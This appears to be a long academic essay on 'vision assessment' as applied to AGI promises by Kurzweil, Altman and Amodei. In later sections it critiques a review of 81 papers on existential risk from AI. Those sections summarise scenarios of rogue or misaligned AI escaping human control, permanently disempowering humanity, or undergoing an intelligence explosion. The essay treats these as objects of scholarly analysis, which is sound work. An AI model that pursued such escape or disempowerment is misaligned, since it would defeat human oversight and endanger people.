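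The case is good evidence that participants used the vision as a point of reference, but weaker evidence that the vision brought them together. E-Energy also paid for the work, and a power company and a software firm could have cooperated for the funding. Ferrari and Lösch add that some of their findings on the smart grid rest mainly on interviews with experts. A comparison with a similar project that had funding but no common vision would help separate the two explanations. Lösch allows for such a project when he says that innovations do not always need visions, only something that serves the same functions. A technical standard or a contract might do so.

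Lösch contrasts the smart grid with nanotechnology, where a vision had effects because people rejected it. Researchers, officials and companies argued about Drexler's nanorobots, agreed that they were too speculative, and in the process worked out which kinds of nanotechnology were worth funding. Lösch therefore denies that the visions failed, although their promises never came true.

If people's acceptance and rejection of a vision both count as signs of its power, it is hard to imagine a vision that would count as powerless. Lösch writes that researchers can always find the four functions in influential visions, but this would be unsurprising if they identify influential visions by those same functions.

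Lösch's third case shows what a negative result might look like. More than 100 scientists in Karlsruhe and Heidelberg belong to a research cluster on 3D printing, whose public vision compared the technology's potential with that of Gutenberg's printing press. Lösch found that this vision played only a small part in the laboratories, where people worked on new materials and printing processes according to present needs and opportunities for collaboration. The assessors then confronted the scientists with other stories about 3D printing, such as its use by local communities or for saving resources, and developed scenarios with them and with outsiders. They wanted the scientists to think more about the social consequences of their research, so in this part of the project the group was studying effects that it was also trying to produce.

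### Visioneering

The Karlsruhe group also studies the people who make visions. The American historian Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneering" for the combination of developing a broad picture of a future radically changed by technology, doing research and engineering to bring it closer, and promoting it to the public and policymakers. His examples of visioneers include Drexler and Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wanted to build colonies in space. Their engineering work distinguishes them from what McCray calls armchair futurists. *Visioneering and the Role of Active Engagement and Assessment* (Cabrera Trujillo, 2014) likewise emphasises that some technology enthusiasts act to shape the future they envision.

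Sand and Schneider take Ray Kurzweil, the promoter of the singularity, as a typical visioneer, but they think McCray pays too much attention to individuals. They propose asking who does the visioneering, how they do it and what results. Politicians, journalists, ministries and social movements may all take part, with very unequal power. They build prototypes, find investors, lobby and form networks. The result may be a product, a law, a protest or something nobody intended. For example, the German energy transition began as a project of local environmental networks and later became a policy that the government tried to steer from the centre.

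Asking who is behind a vision can correct a popular story about its origin. Sand and Schneider introduce Sabine Pfeiffer's study of "Industry 4.0", the vision of a fourth industrial revolution in digitally networked factories. Three German engineers usually get the credit for it, but Pfeiffer traced it to the economic crisis of 2009 and to the agenda of powerful networks in business and politics.

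Another study in the same collection, by Franziska Engels and Anna Verena Münch, followed a former gas facility in Berlin from 2007 onwards. Its developers first planned a commercial site and then an international scientific forum, but could realise neither. Investors, tenants and political partners kept wanting different things until the government's decision to transform the energy system gave the plans some stability. Sand and Schneider suggest this is a counterexample to older research on guiding visions, which held that a vision makes expectations more alike.

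The wider concept makes it hard to say how visioneering differs from campaigning in general, because Sand and Schneider allow for visioneers who have no interest in changing technology and even for some who want to keep things as they are. With McCray's narrower version, an analyst can check whether the people who promote a future are also building it. A company that trains AI models and predicts AGI meets this test, while an essayist who makes the same prediction does not. The company has both inside knowledge and something to sell, so there is reason to take its prediction more seriously and to examine it more closely.

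### The Futures Circle, step by step

Hermeneutic assessment provides long lists of questions but little guidance on the order in which to ask them. In *The Futures Circle*, Mehnert (2024) calls the research "often rather erratic" and finds the questions overwhelming to deal with all at once. He sorts them into three steps.

The steps come from *Time and Narrative*, by the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, which examines how stories acquire meaning. Ricoeur argued that an author begins with their culture's existing understanding of human action, symbols and time (prefiguration). The author then selects events and arranges them into a plot (configuration). Finally, reading the story changes how people see their own world (refiguration). The next author starts from this changed understanding, so the process forms a circle or, as Mehnert prefers, a spiral.

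Mehnert illustrates the three steps with many visions, but his remarks on mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind onto a computer, touch on all of them.

**Prefiguration.** The analyst begins with the content of the vision and looks for what its authors took from their culture, such as hopes, fears, values and ideas of what a human being is, and for what they left out. For example, Mehnert sees the wish for immortality and a mechanical picture of human beings behind mind uploading. This step should produce a list of such assumptions.

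Comparing countries can provide evidence for these claims. Mehnert cites Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's study of government policy on nuclear power. The US government saw itself as a responsible regulator that had to contain a dangerous technology, while the South Korean government saw the technology as a route to prosperity and national strength. Since both countries had nuclear reactors, the technology alone cannot explain the difference.

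**Configuration.** The analyst next examines the form of the vision, such as a novel, film, company presentation or prototype, including its language, metaphors, images and genre. A writer can claim that everyone will be happy in the future, but a film-maker has to show what that happiness looks like. Science fiction authors often make the technology a source of trouble because their stories need conflict, while a company seeking partners and investors tries to make the same technology look natural and familiar. This step should show how much of the message comes from the form. Without it, an analyst might mistake the gloom of a novel about mind uploading for evidence of public fear, when it mainly serves the plot.

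**Refiguration.** In the last step, the analyst studies how people receive the vision and what changes as a result. People may form alliances, fund research, demand regulation or begin to use an old word in a new way. Mehnert's example is the company Nectome, which announced that it could scan a living person's brain to revive the mind on a computer later. The procedure would have killed the person, and the company soon withdrew its claims. Mehnert thinks firms can announce such things partly because decades of science fiction have made them seem plausible. He also argues that talk of uploading has changed the concept of mind, which now tends to mean whatever instruments can measure. The analyst can use these findings in the first step of the next assessment.

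The third step makes the largest claims and needs the most evidence. Nectome's announcement and retreat are documented, but Mehnert offers no survey or comparison of texts to show that people's idea of the mind has changed, or that uploading changed it. He also calls Moore's law, the rule that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years, a "plausible fiction" that became a self-fulfilling prophecy because each firm expected its rivals to keep up the pace and did not want to fall behind. That may explain why the firms invested so much, but engineers could measure the doubling on real chips, and shared belief could not have produced it if physics had not allowed it.

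### Would two teams agree?

Mehnert says that hermeneutic assessment has no strict set of rules. He believes that a single clear method for all cases would oversimplify the subject. The different skills of the early Karlsruhe teams may have affected what they found. Neither Mehnert's article nor Lösch's chapter describes any attempt to compare two teams' independent readings of the same vision.

Such a comparison is possible for some questions. Researchers who classify texts often have two people do the work separately and then calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

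κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams each read the same 100 statements about AGI and decide whether the speaker presents it as inevitable. They agree on 80. If each team answers yes half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The teams could then use the 20 disputed statements to improve their definition of "inevitable".

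This works well for metaphors, genres and explicit promises. It works less well for a claim that a vision expresses a hidden wish for immortality, because the claim concerns the vision as a whole and two teams might never think of the same wish. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong, since teams with the same training may make the same mistakes.

The Karlsruhe group sets a different standard. Lösch writes in Frey and colleagues that vision assessment should make the meanings people give to a technology visible and traceable, so that others can debate them. By this standard, a good reading includes the steps from the text to the conclusion, so that a critic can say where it goes wrong. Different readings are then less of a problem, because each may bring out a premise that the other leaves out. But two traceable readings can still contradict each other, and a parliament would need to know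 which to believe.

Mehnert's article gives two explanations for gloomy science fiction that can be tested against each other. He reads cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about powerless people in a world of advanced technology, as an expression of how people felt in the 1980s about rapid technical change and free-market politics. Elsewhere he says that science fiction is often gloomy because stories need conflict. Both explanations may be partly right. If the gloom came mainly from the politics of the 1980s, it should be much weaker in science fiction from calmer periods, whereas if it came mainly from the needs of storytelling, it should be about as strong in any decade. A reading that passes such a check is more credible than one that only fits the text its author chose.

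Analysts can also disagree because they choose different texts. An analyst who collects company presentations will find a different vision of AGI from one who collects films or technical papers. In *Facts or fiction?*, Karafyllis (2009) questioned, partly on methodological grounds, whether vision assessment was a suitable tool for technology assessment at all, and argued that it is closely related to scenario techniques. If so, it probably shares a weakness of scenarios, whose results depend heavily on what the assessors include. Teams could reduce this problem by fixing their rules for selecting texts before reading any.

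Claims about the effects of visions are easier to check in one respect, because minutes, budgets and interviews can show who used a vision and when. Explaining those effects is harder. Lösch says that field observation shows how a vision works, but that researchers need broader social theories, such as theories of hype or political economy, to explain why one vision succeeds and another does not. Two teams could watch the same smart grid experiment and agree on who joined and what they built, yet one might attribute the vision's success to inflated expectations and the other to the interests of the power companies.

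## What the approach finds in promises of AGI and the singularity

Grunwald's book on AI for general readers, *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("the inferior human being"), came out in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. ITAS's *The inferior human being* (2018), a notice from his institute, describes it as a look at what to expect if society does not consciously shape technological change. In *Der unterlegene Mensch* (2019), Grunwald wrote that he wanted to keep widespread worries about digitalisation from ending in passive fatalism. He also warned against leaving the course of digitalisation to computer experts or to global AI and data companies.

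### Technology as the goal of history

In *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns*, the printed version of a July 2019 lecture at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, Grunwald (2020) argues that people have always understood technology as a means to ends they set themselves. Some futurists now reverse this, seeing a technically perfect civilisation as the goal of history and human beings as a stage on the way to it. A few also expect technology to redeem people from the defects of human existence. Grunwald calls this view eschatological, after the part of theology that deals with the end of the world and salvation.

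Grunwald distinguishes two waves of expectations. From about 2000, enthusiasts for human enhancement hoped that people would improve their bodies and brains step by step until they merged with machines. More recently, others have expected AI and robots to replace people altogether. Grunwald illustrates this with three media stories. In the first, a digital teacher talks to thirty pupils individually at the same time, with endless patience and incorruptible marking. In the second, a digital judge can consult every case in legal history and is unaffected by moods. In the third, a political machine authorised by the Bundestag calculates the best possible law in a few seconds.

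Grunwald is interested in how the storytellers describe human beings. In these stories, human teachers, judges and politicians are tired, moody, selfish and corrupt, while algorithms are objective and all-knowing. He likens this to a children's card game in which players compare cars by top speed and horsepower. Comparing people with algorithms in this way only works if a person is also a machine, "a kind of computer on two legs", and in that case the person always loses. Grunwald concludes that people who find such stories plausible have already accepted a low opinion of themselves. He also thinks that visions of technology partly fill a gap left by the decline of religion, and that redemption through technology appeals to people because they could bring it about without depending on the grace of a god.

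The lecture contains little evidence of how common this attitude is. Grunwald mentions a considerable response in media and surveys but names no survey, and he quotes Nietzsche and Charlie Chaplin at length but none of the futurists. He also attributes the idea of a "great singularity", in which AI takes power, to both Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although Bostrom is best known for warning about that outcome.

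Grunwald then makes four criticisms of the hope for redemption:

1. For two hundred years technical progress has brought unwanted side effects along with its benefits. Anyone who promises paradise has to explain how these will stop, and he finds no such explanation.
2. It is trivial that a machine is better than people at something, because otherwise nobody would build it. A spade digs better than a hand, but nobody concludes that the future belongs to the spade.
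3. No mysterious force drives progress. People write every line of code, and they do it for companies, governments or secret services that have interests of their own.
4. Talk of machines that think and decide gives computer programs a human dignity that they do not have.

The third point is now dated, since AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, though people still decide what to build and why. The second has held up better. Grunwald concedes that algorithms and robots may one day surpass people in everything that can be compared technically, so his case against abdication does not depend on AI staying weak. Even AGI's superior performance would not by itself give people a reason to step aside.

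### Kurzweil's singularity

The idea that Grunwald criticises predates the recent progress in AI. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected the possibility of runaway AI in the 1940s. Two decades later, Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines keep improving themselves. By the late 1980s, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had extended this into the singularity, which critics mock as "the rapture of the geeks".

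In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that the first two decades of the twenty-first century would bring greater changes than the whole of the twentieth, driven by what he called the law of accelerating returns. Sand and Schneider, who treat him as a typical visioneer, judged in 2017 that many of the book's predictions had failed and that Kurzweil had confused computation, intelligence and consciousness. They found the book's reception remarkable. Several eminent philosophers reviewed it, all critically, and one of them, Colin McGinn, asked whether the idea of machines taking over might be a clever marketing ploy by an AI industry seeking investment.

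Sand and Schneider call this a legitimate question, given Kurzweil's businesses and his work for Google, and use it to shift from whether the predictions were accurate to how people used them. They also note that Kurzweil is inconsistent about whether the future he predicts depends on human effort. He writes of the "inexorable emergence" of intelligent machines, but elsewhere allows some freedom in their design and urges readers to take the path towards them. He would not need to urge readers if the outcome were inevitable, which supports Sand and Schneider's view that he was campaigning for a future as well as forecasting it.

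They could make this point without settling whether machines would ever match human intelligence, and the failed predictions do not settle that question either. Kurzweil's forecast for the years up to 2020 was too bold by almost any measure. In 2005 he set the singularity for 2045 and wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His poor record on near dates is a reason to trust him less on distant ones, but other people have since made similar forecasts for their own reasons.

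### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

In 2024 the heads of two leading AI companies published visions of this kind within weeks of each other. In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI (2024) put humanity on the threshold of superintelligence and shared prosperity, provided that computing power becomes cheap and many people get the benefits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer essay about what could happen "if everything goes right". He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and expects them to defeat most diseases within five to ten years of their arrival.

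Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares the two texts. He works in a neighbouring tradition to Grunwald's, the study of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are visions of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support and people perform in public. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept in their comparison of nuclear policies, and Barkett applies it to companies. His method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how the choice of words presents some things as natural and leaves others out. He chose two essays of the same type and period, by competitors with different reputations, so that any common features would be less likely to come from one man's personality. He found four rhetorical operations in both:

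1. **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
2. **Teleological naturalisation.** The author presents AGI as the next step in a history that was already heading there. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of contested research and investment in three words, "deep learning worked".
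3. **Qualified acknowledgment.** The author admits a risk and at once absorbs it into the good news. Altman answers worries about jobs by pointing out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
4. **Implicit indispensability.** The author never advertises his company, but describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like it. The word "we" moves between humanity and the firm.

Barkett infers that the pattern comes at least partly from the position the two companies share. He acknowledges that he read only two texts, has no evidence of how audiences received them, and has no comparable company that writes differently. Imitation and common market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

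Some of Barkett's readings are also stricter than the texts support. Barkett argues that Amodei's opening modesty is not genuine because it does not narrow the claims that follow. But Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, such as the speed of experiments on living cells, and puts mind uploading outside his five-to-ten-year timeframe. Barkett also reads the phrase "eternal 1991" as a promise that AI will secure liberal democracy for good. Amodei writes only that his strategy "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". For Altman, Barkett's only example of self-exemption is a short passage about risk, which could equally be classed as qualified acknowledgment. If both a long list of reservations and a brief remark count as self-exemption, it will be easy to find in almost any optimistic text.

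Barkett's finding about history is better supported, because both authors present AI as part of a direction humanity was already taking. Optimistic essays by people who don't run AI companies could test his explanation. If those essays show the same four operations, the operations probably belong to the genre. If most of them lack the fourth, his appeal to the companies' position becomes more convincing.

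### Deep hype

The promise of AGI has lasted much longer than ordinary hype, which ends when a product disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposes the term "deep hype" to explain this in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines it as long-term overpromising about a transformed civilisation, set so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify the promise now. AGI's supporters can therefore sustain attention and investment without ever facing a final disappointment.

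In his account, the promise depends on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about the technology itself, as nobody agrees on what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come or how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Companies and investors fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, which people take more seriously than they would a novel because they come from scientists and engineers.

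Altman's best-known forecast fits the account well because it sets no date on which a critic could show that he was wrong. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quotes him as writing, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Two thousand days from his essay would end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, but "a few thousand" has no agreed upper limit. Altman added that it might take longer, though he was confident of getting there.

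Amodei's essay defers the test differently, because its five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If it never arrives, nobody can say that the diseases should be gone by now. He also notes that people might double the human lifespan within that period without yet knowing it. The expected arrival date has moved too. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away, according to Fortune (2026).

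Other forecasts can be checked, including several that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. His colleague Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least 100 billion dollars in profits, which can be verified from financial accounts, although profits reveal little about intelligence. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and AI systems have since done that. The concept of deep hype therefore describes only some promises about AGI, and an analyst has to assess each promise individually.

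### Six claims from *Machines of Loving Grace*

An essay like Amodei's contains many kinds of claim, and Grunwald's six ingredients are one way to separate them. The claims below follow the order of his ingredients.

1. **Established knowledge.** Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that science is short of talented people, which is a natural view for a former biologist who now runs an AI company. The dates do not show whether a cleverer researcher could have seen it sooner or whether other discoveries had to come first.

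2. **Estimates with some support.** Powerful AI could make such major discoveries at least ten times as frequent and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei argues that a few researchers make many of the discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries do not depend on each other. The estimate reveals a belief that intelligence is the scarce resource in science. Whether the figure is right depends on how the rest of biology responds. Amodei thinks major discoveries drive more than half of all progress and that most of the remainder follows from them. Suppose they drive exactly half and the other half keeps its old pace. Progress would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of it would take about 9 to 18 years.

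3. **Values.** If AI enriches the developed world and does little for poor countries, people should regard this as a terrible moral failure. Amodei assumes that his readers accept some duty to strangers, and he assigns the work to AI companies and to policymakers in rich countries. People in poor countries appear mainly as those who receive help, as Barkett also points out. A biologist could not confirm or refute the value judgement, and it gives no indication of whether anyone will act on it.

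4. **"All else equal" conditions.** Better health and higher living standards should, "all things equal", promote democracy, as they have to some extent in the past. This keeps alive a hope that was common in the West after the Cold War. Amodei himself mentions that American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China and that it did not. He also says that AI could give autocrats better surveillance and propaganda, so all else may well not be equal. Political scientists can study how strong the link has been, but not yet how it will hold up against such tools.

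5. **Ad hoc suppositions.** Powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon. Amodei says openly that he is assuming this in order to discuss what happens afterwards. That he could begin there suggests how seriously many readers already took the prospect in 2024. The supposition has no support in the essay, but it may have some elsewhere.

6. **Utopian ideas.** A coalition of democracies uses its lead in AI to win over most of the world, and the result is an "eternal 1991". The date is revealing, because 1991 was the year the Soviet Union dissolved and a high point of Western confidence. A Russian or Chinese author would hardly choose it as the name of a happy future. The choice says nothing about whether the coalition could keep its lead.

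Some claims are hard to categorise. Amodei supports his claim about doubling the human lifespan partly by extending a past trend and partly by citing drugs that lengthen the maximum life of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. One analyst might call this an estimate with some support, and another might call it a utopia because a result in rats is far from a doubling in people. The categories also do not rank claims by truth.

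Sorting the claims shows whether a disagreement is about forecasts or about what kind of world is desirable. Critics who doubt the tenfold rate can ask biologists how much of their time they spend waiting for experiments. But someone who dislikes "eternal 1991" may accept every forecast in the essay and still want a different world.

Grunwald's 2019 interpretation fits Amodei's essay only in part. Like the tellers of Grunwald's three stories, Amodei contrasts biased and arbitrary human judges with a technology that could be more impartial. But he says explicitly that he wants AI only to assist judges, not to replace them. Grunwald had argued that an automatic judge would miss the point of law, which is to weigh each case carefully and not simply to execute rules. Amodei agrees that ordinary code cannot make the law fully mechanical, but hopes that AI can handle such judgements because it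 can deal with vague concepts. The two disagree about what a machine can do, and their views of humanity don't settle that question.

Amodei is even closer to Grunwald on the worth of human beings. He thinks it is a mistake to consider a task meaningless because an AI could do it better, and he believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships with other people. In his essay, technology is mainly a means to human health and freedom. He does think history has a goal, which is democracy and Enlightenment values, and he hopes AI will help people reach it sooner. Grunwald's description of technology as the goal itself fits Kurzweil and the transhumanists better than it fits Amodei.

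### Does a suspect origin make a promise doubtful?

Interpreters of AGI often point out that a promise resembles religion or helps to sell something. Readers can easily conclude from this that the promise is probably false. For example, TechSpot, a technology news site, noted that Altman's "few thousand days" claim came while OpenAI was trying to raise 6 to 6.5 billion dollars.

Philosophers call it a genetic fallacy to judge a belief by where it comes from instead of by the reasons for it. Yet origins do sometimes matter, and probability theory shows how. After a statement, the odds that a claim is true are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

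probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if it is false

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by some date, and then a chief executive who needs money predicts it. If the executive would make the prediction with 90 per cent probability whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 30 per cent. If he would make it with 90 per cent probability when it was true but 60 per cent when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 39 per cent. The commercial motive can make the prediction worthless as evidence, but it does not push the estimate below 30 per cent. That would require evidence from executives' records that they are more likely to make such predictions when they are false.

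Grunwald argues from such a record when he remarks that people have told several stories of redemption through technology and that the redemption never came. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will free people from suffering and death. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will do most intellectual work, because that is a prediction about what computers can do, and some such predictions have come true. Forecasts can also be made without the religious style. Amodei avoids it on purpose, and Barkett observes that Amodei's forecasts are no less radical for their clinical language. Since an author can state the same forecast in either style, the style does not determine whether it is true.

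Commercial interest is better evidence when the promise concerns the company's own behaviour. Grba doubts that technology companies would share their gains with all humanity, given how they have behaved so far. This inference is sound because past conduct is evidence of future conduct, though it is not evidence of whether a machine can improve itself.

The suspicious origin of a belief can also explain why people still hold it after other evidence has undermined it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) first states that all existing AI systems are undoubtedly limited to specific domains and that no reliable evidence shows AGI to be possible on present computers. It then suggests that people keep discussing AGI because of business motives and science fiction. This order is right, but it makes the argument depend on the technical claim about existing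 systems, which is hard to maintain when they translate, write software and prove theorems. Rehak also defines AGI as requiring consciousness and emotions, so a system could fall short of his definition and still do most intellectual work.

Belsunces Gonçalves moves from interpreting AGI narratives to judging that AGI is infeasible. He first says that experts disagree about its feasibility, and cites two who think language models already amount to AGI. Later he writes that AGI works as a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". His analysis of vague definitions and venture capital does not support this later claim.

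Interpreters can reply that their method does not require such a step. Barkett objects that Altman's and Amodei's visions are no substitute for public deliberation, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing they are wrong about AGI. He wants forums in which companies have to acknowledge their interests and present their decisions as choices. That demand would be just as reasonable if every forecast in both essays came true, because the people whose lives would change had no part in writing them. Similarly, Grunwald does not have to take a position on how good machines will become to ask why people compare themselves with them.

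The reply holds only if interpreters also choose their words carefully. "Overpromising" and "hype" mean that someone has promised more than will come, and "illusion", Grunwald's word for redemption through technology, is a judgement about the future. Interpreters who use these words have already judged whether the promises will come true, which the method was supposed to leave open, and they should give readers the technical or historical evidence for that judgement.

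## What the approach finds in narratives of AI catastrophe

Researchers from Grunwald's institute have also applied vision assessment to warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and looked for the unstated assumptions that make such a catastrophe seem plausible. They concluded that these scenarios are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritize.

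The warnings had become politically important by then. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety then collected signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

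The German research ministry funded the review as part of a project on whether AI could escape human control. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the team also planned interviews and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'.

### Three questions and 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues put three questions to the literature:

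1. How do the papers define AI, how do they connect it with existential risk, and what do they understand by risk?
2. How do they deal with time, probability and plausibility when they write about an AI out of control?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Assessors usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. The three authors think this is particularly difficult for existential risks, because nobody can verify or falsify the futures involved. Following Grunwald, they also rule out using scenarios. They therefore examined each paper's background assumptions, metaphors, exaggerations and omissions.

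A team of three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic literature, on 27 September 2024. Their search terms combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and also covered "uncontrollable" and "rogue" AI. They found 159 records in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science, or 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, then excluded 29 during close reading for not meeting the criteria, which required papers to be in English and mainly about existential risk. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a common coding sheet.

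Bareis and colleagues give no counts for their results, writing instead that "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" share a feature, which could mean 20 papers or 60. They also do not report how often two readers of the same paper agreed. But they have published the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so another team could classify the papers independently and compare the results.

### Rivals and conscious machines

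Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. They refer to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or to computers that beat human champions at chess and Go. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game is poor evidence of general ability. They also think the comparison makes AI look like humanity's rival from the start. One of their examples is a very hard test for AI models called "Humanity's Last Exam", which its makers first wanted to call "Humanity's Last Stand". The test dates from 2025, so it cannot have come from the 81 papers. Its name is evidence of how its makers wanted to attract attention.

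Other papers define dangerous AI by what it can do. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, writes that such systems would presumably have to surpass people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion or hacking.

Many of the papers connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides the future into before and after machines become conscious of themselves. Bareis and colleagues observe that when authors make this connection, they often switch from AI to AGI or the singularity without explaining how one turns into the other. They find an "almost messianic" confidence in some papers and suggest that AGI is more a mindset than a theory. They also note that philosophers and neuroscientists have long disputed whether more computation could ever produce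 consciousness.

This criticism is fair when authors simply assume that machines will become conscious, but it does not affect Dung's definition. A system that planned, persuaded and hacked better than any human could be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. To judge how widely the criticism applies, a reader would need to know how many of the 81 papers rely on machine consciousness for their conclusions and how many only mention it.

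A few papers avoid the problem of definition. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from the rights an AI system might violate, such as the right to life, and argue that rules based on these rights could cover self-driving cars as well as more advanced machines.

### Calculated probabilities and sudden loss of control

Many of the papers estimate when AI will become dangerous and how likely this is. Several cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In 2019, Alexey Turchin put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues also report an estimate by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that AI agents built on language models could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI, whose goals conflict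 with human interests, to about 0.05 per cent.

Bareis and colleagues believe such figures make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". Claiming that a measure would lower the risk by a certain percentage also implies that people ought to take it.

A numerical estimate can look more exact than the evidence behind it, but it makes a claim easier to challenge because critics can compare it with other estimates and eventually with what happens. The review's verdict that these futures are not plausible contains no number, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

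Small probabilities also matter when the possible loss is enormous. With eight billion people alive, a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of four million lives. A government might want to act on this even though the catastrophe would probably never happen. The same calculation explains why the three authors are suspicious. Somebody can invent a small probability and still get a huge expected loss, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for the probability.

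Bareis and colleagues also connect the calculations with longtermism, which they describe as the view that all possible future lives are worth more than those of people living now. Longtermists themselves usually make the weaker claim that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Lavazza and Vilaça, in one of the 81 papers, suggest humanity could prepare humanoid robots as its "heirs" in case it dies out. Another author, Hyde, calls it "utter folly" to think we have obligations about a time a million years away. People can worry about extinction without taking a side in this dispute, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

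Some papers describe a sudden loss of control. One author suggests that AGI could be a "momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence, and another describes an unstoppable intelligence explosion. Bareis and colleagues argue that such stories make people feel they have little time to act, without making clear which warning signs to look for. They prefer the arguments of the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that intelligence can keep growing at an accelerating rate. He points to slower progress in hardware, falling research productivity and the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

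This part of the review also covers an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a debate between him and the economist Robin Hanson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns about superintelligence, published both texts itself, so they are not the kind of journal literature the review was meant to cover.

### Chips, money and politics

Bareis and colleagues found that "almost no contribution" discussed the conditions under which people develop AI. Most authors treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. They hardly mention investment, training data or server farms, and none of them starts from conflicts over computer chips, financial bubbles or the concentration of infrastructure in a few companies. Bareis and colleagues suggest that this may be because computer scientists and analytical philosophers dominate the discussion.

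They name a few exceptions. Thorstad discusses the limits of chip production. Leggett compares superintelligence with the corporate economy, which he thinks already manipulates individuals better than any human could, with the single goal of a return on capital.

This is the most useful finding in the review. An AI system needs chips, electricity and funding, so a forecast that ignores all three is incomplete. But a more complete forecast would not necessarily be more reassuring, because while a shortage of chips could delay dangerous AI, competition between companies or governments could tempt developers to neglect safety.

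Some writers on catastrophe do take competition into account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises earlier accounts, including one with four categories of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI.

### A checklist for readers

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. It has five groups of questions, which in shortened form are:

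- **Comparison with people.** Do the authors justify claims about progress with games and benchmarks? Do they equate human abilities with those of machines, and which metaphors do they use?
- **Speculative assumptions.** Do they define AI by consciousness or similar properties? Do they switch from AI to AGI, and by what criteria does one become the other? What would prove that people had lost control?
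- **Signs of development.** Do they expect steady growth, exponential growth or growth that depends on circumstances? Do they present catastrophe as something they can calculate? How confident is their tone?
- **Social and material conditions.** Do they consider the economy, ownership, infrastructure and regulation, or rely mainly on theory and models?
- **Speakers.** Do the authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI?

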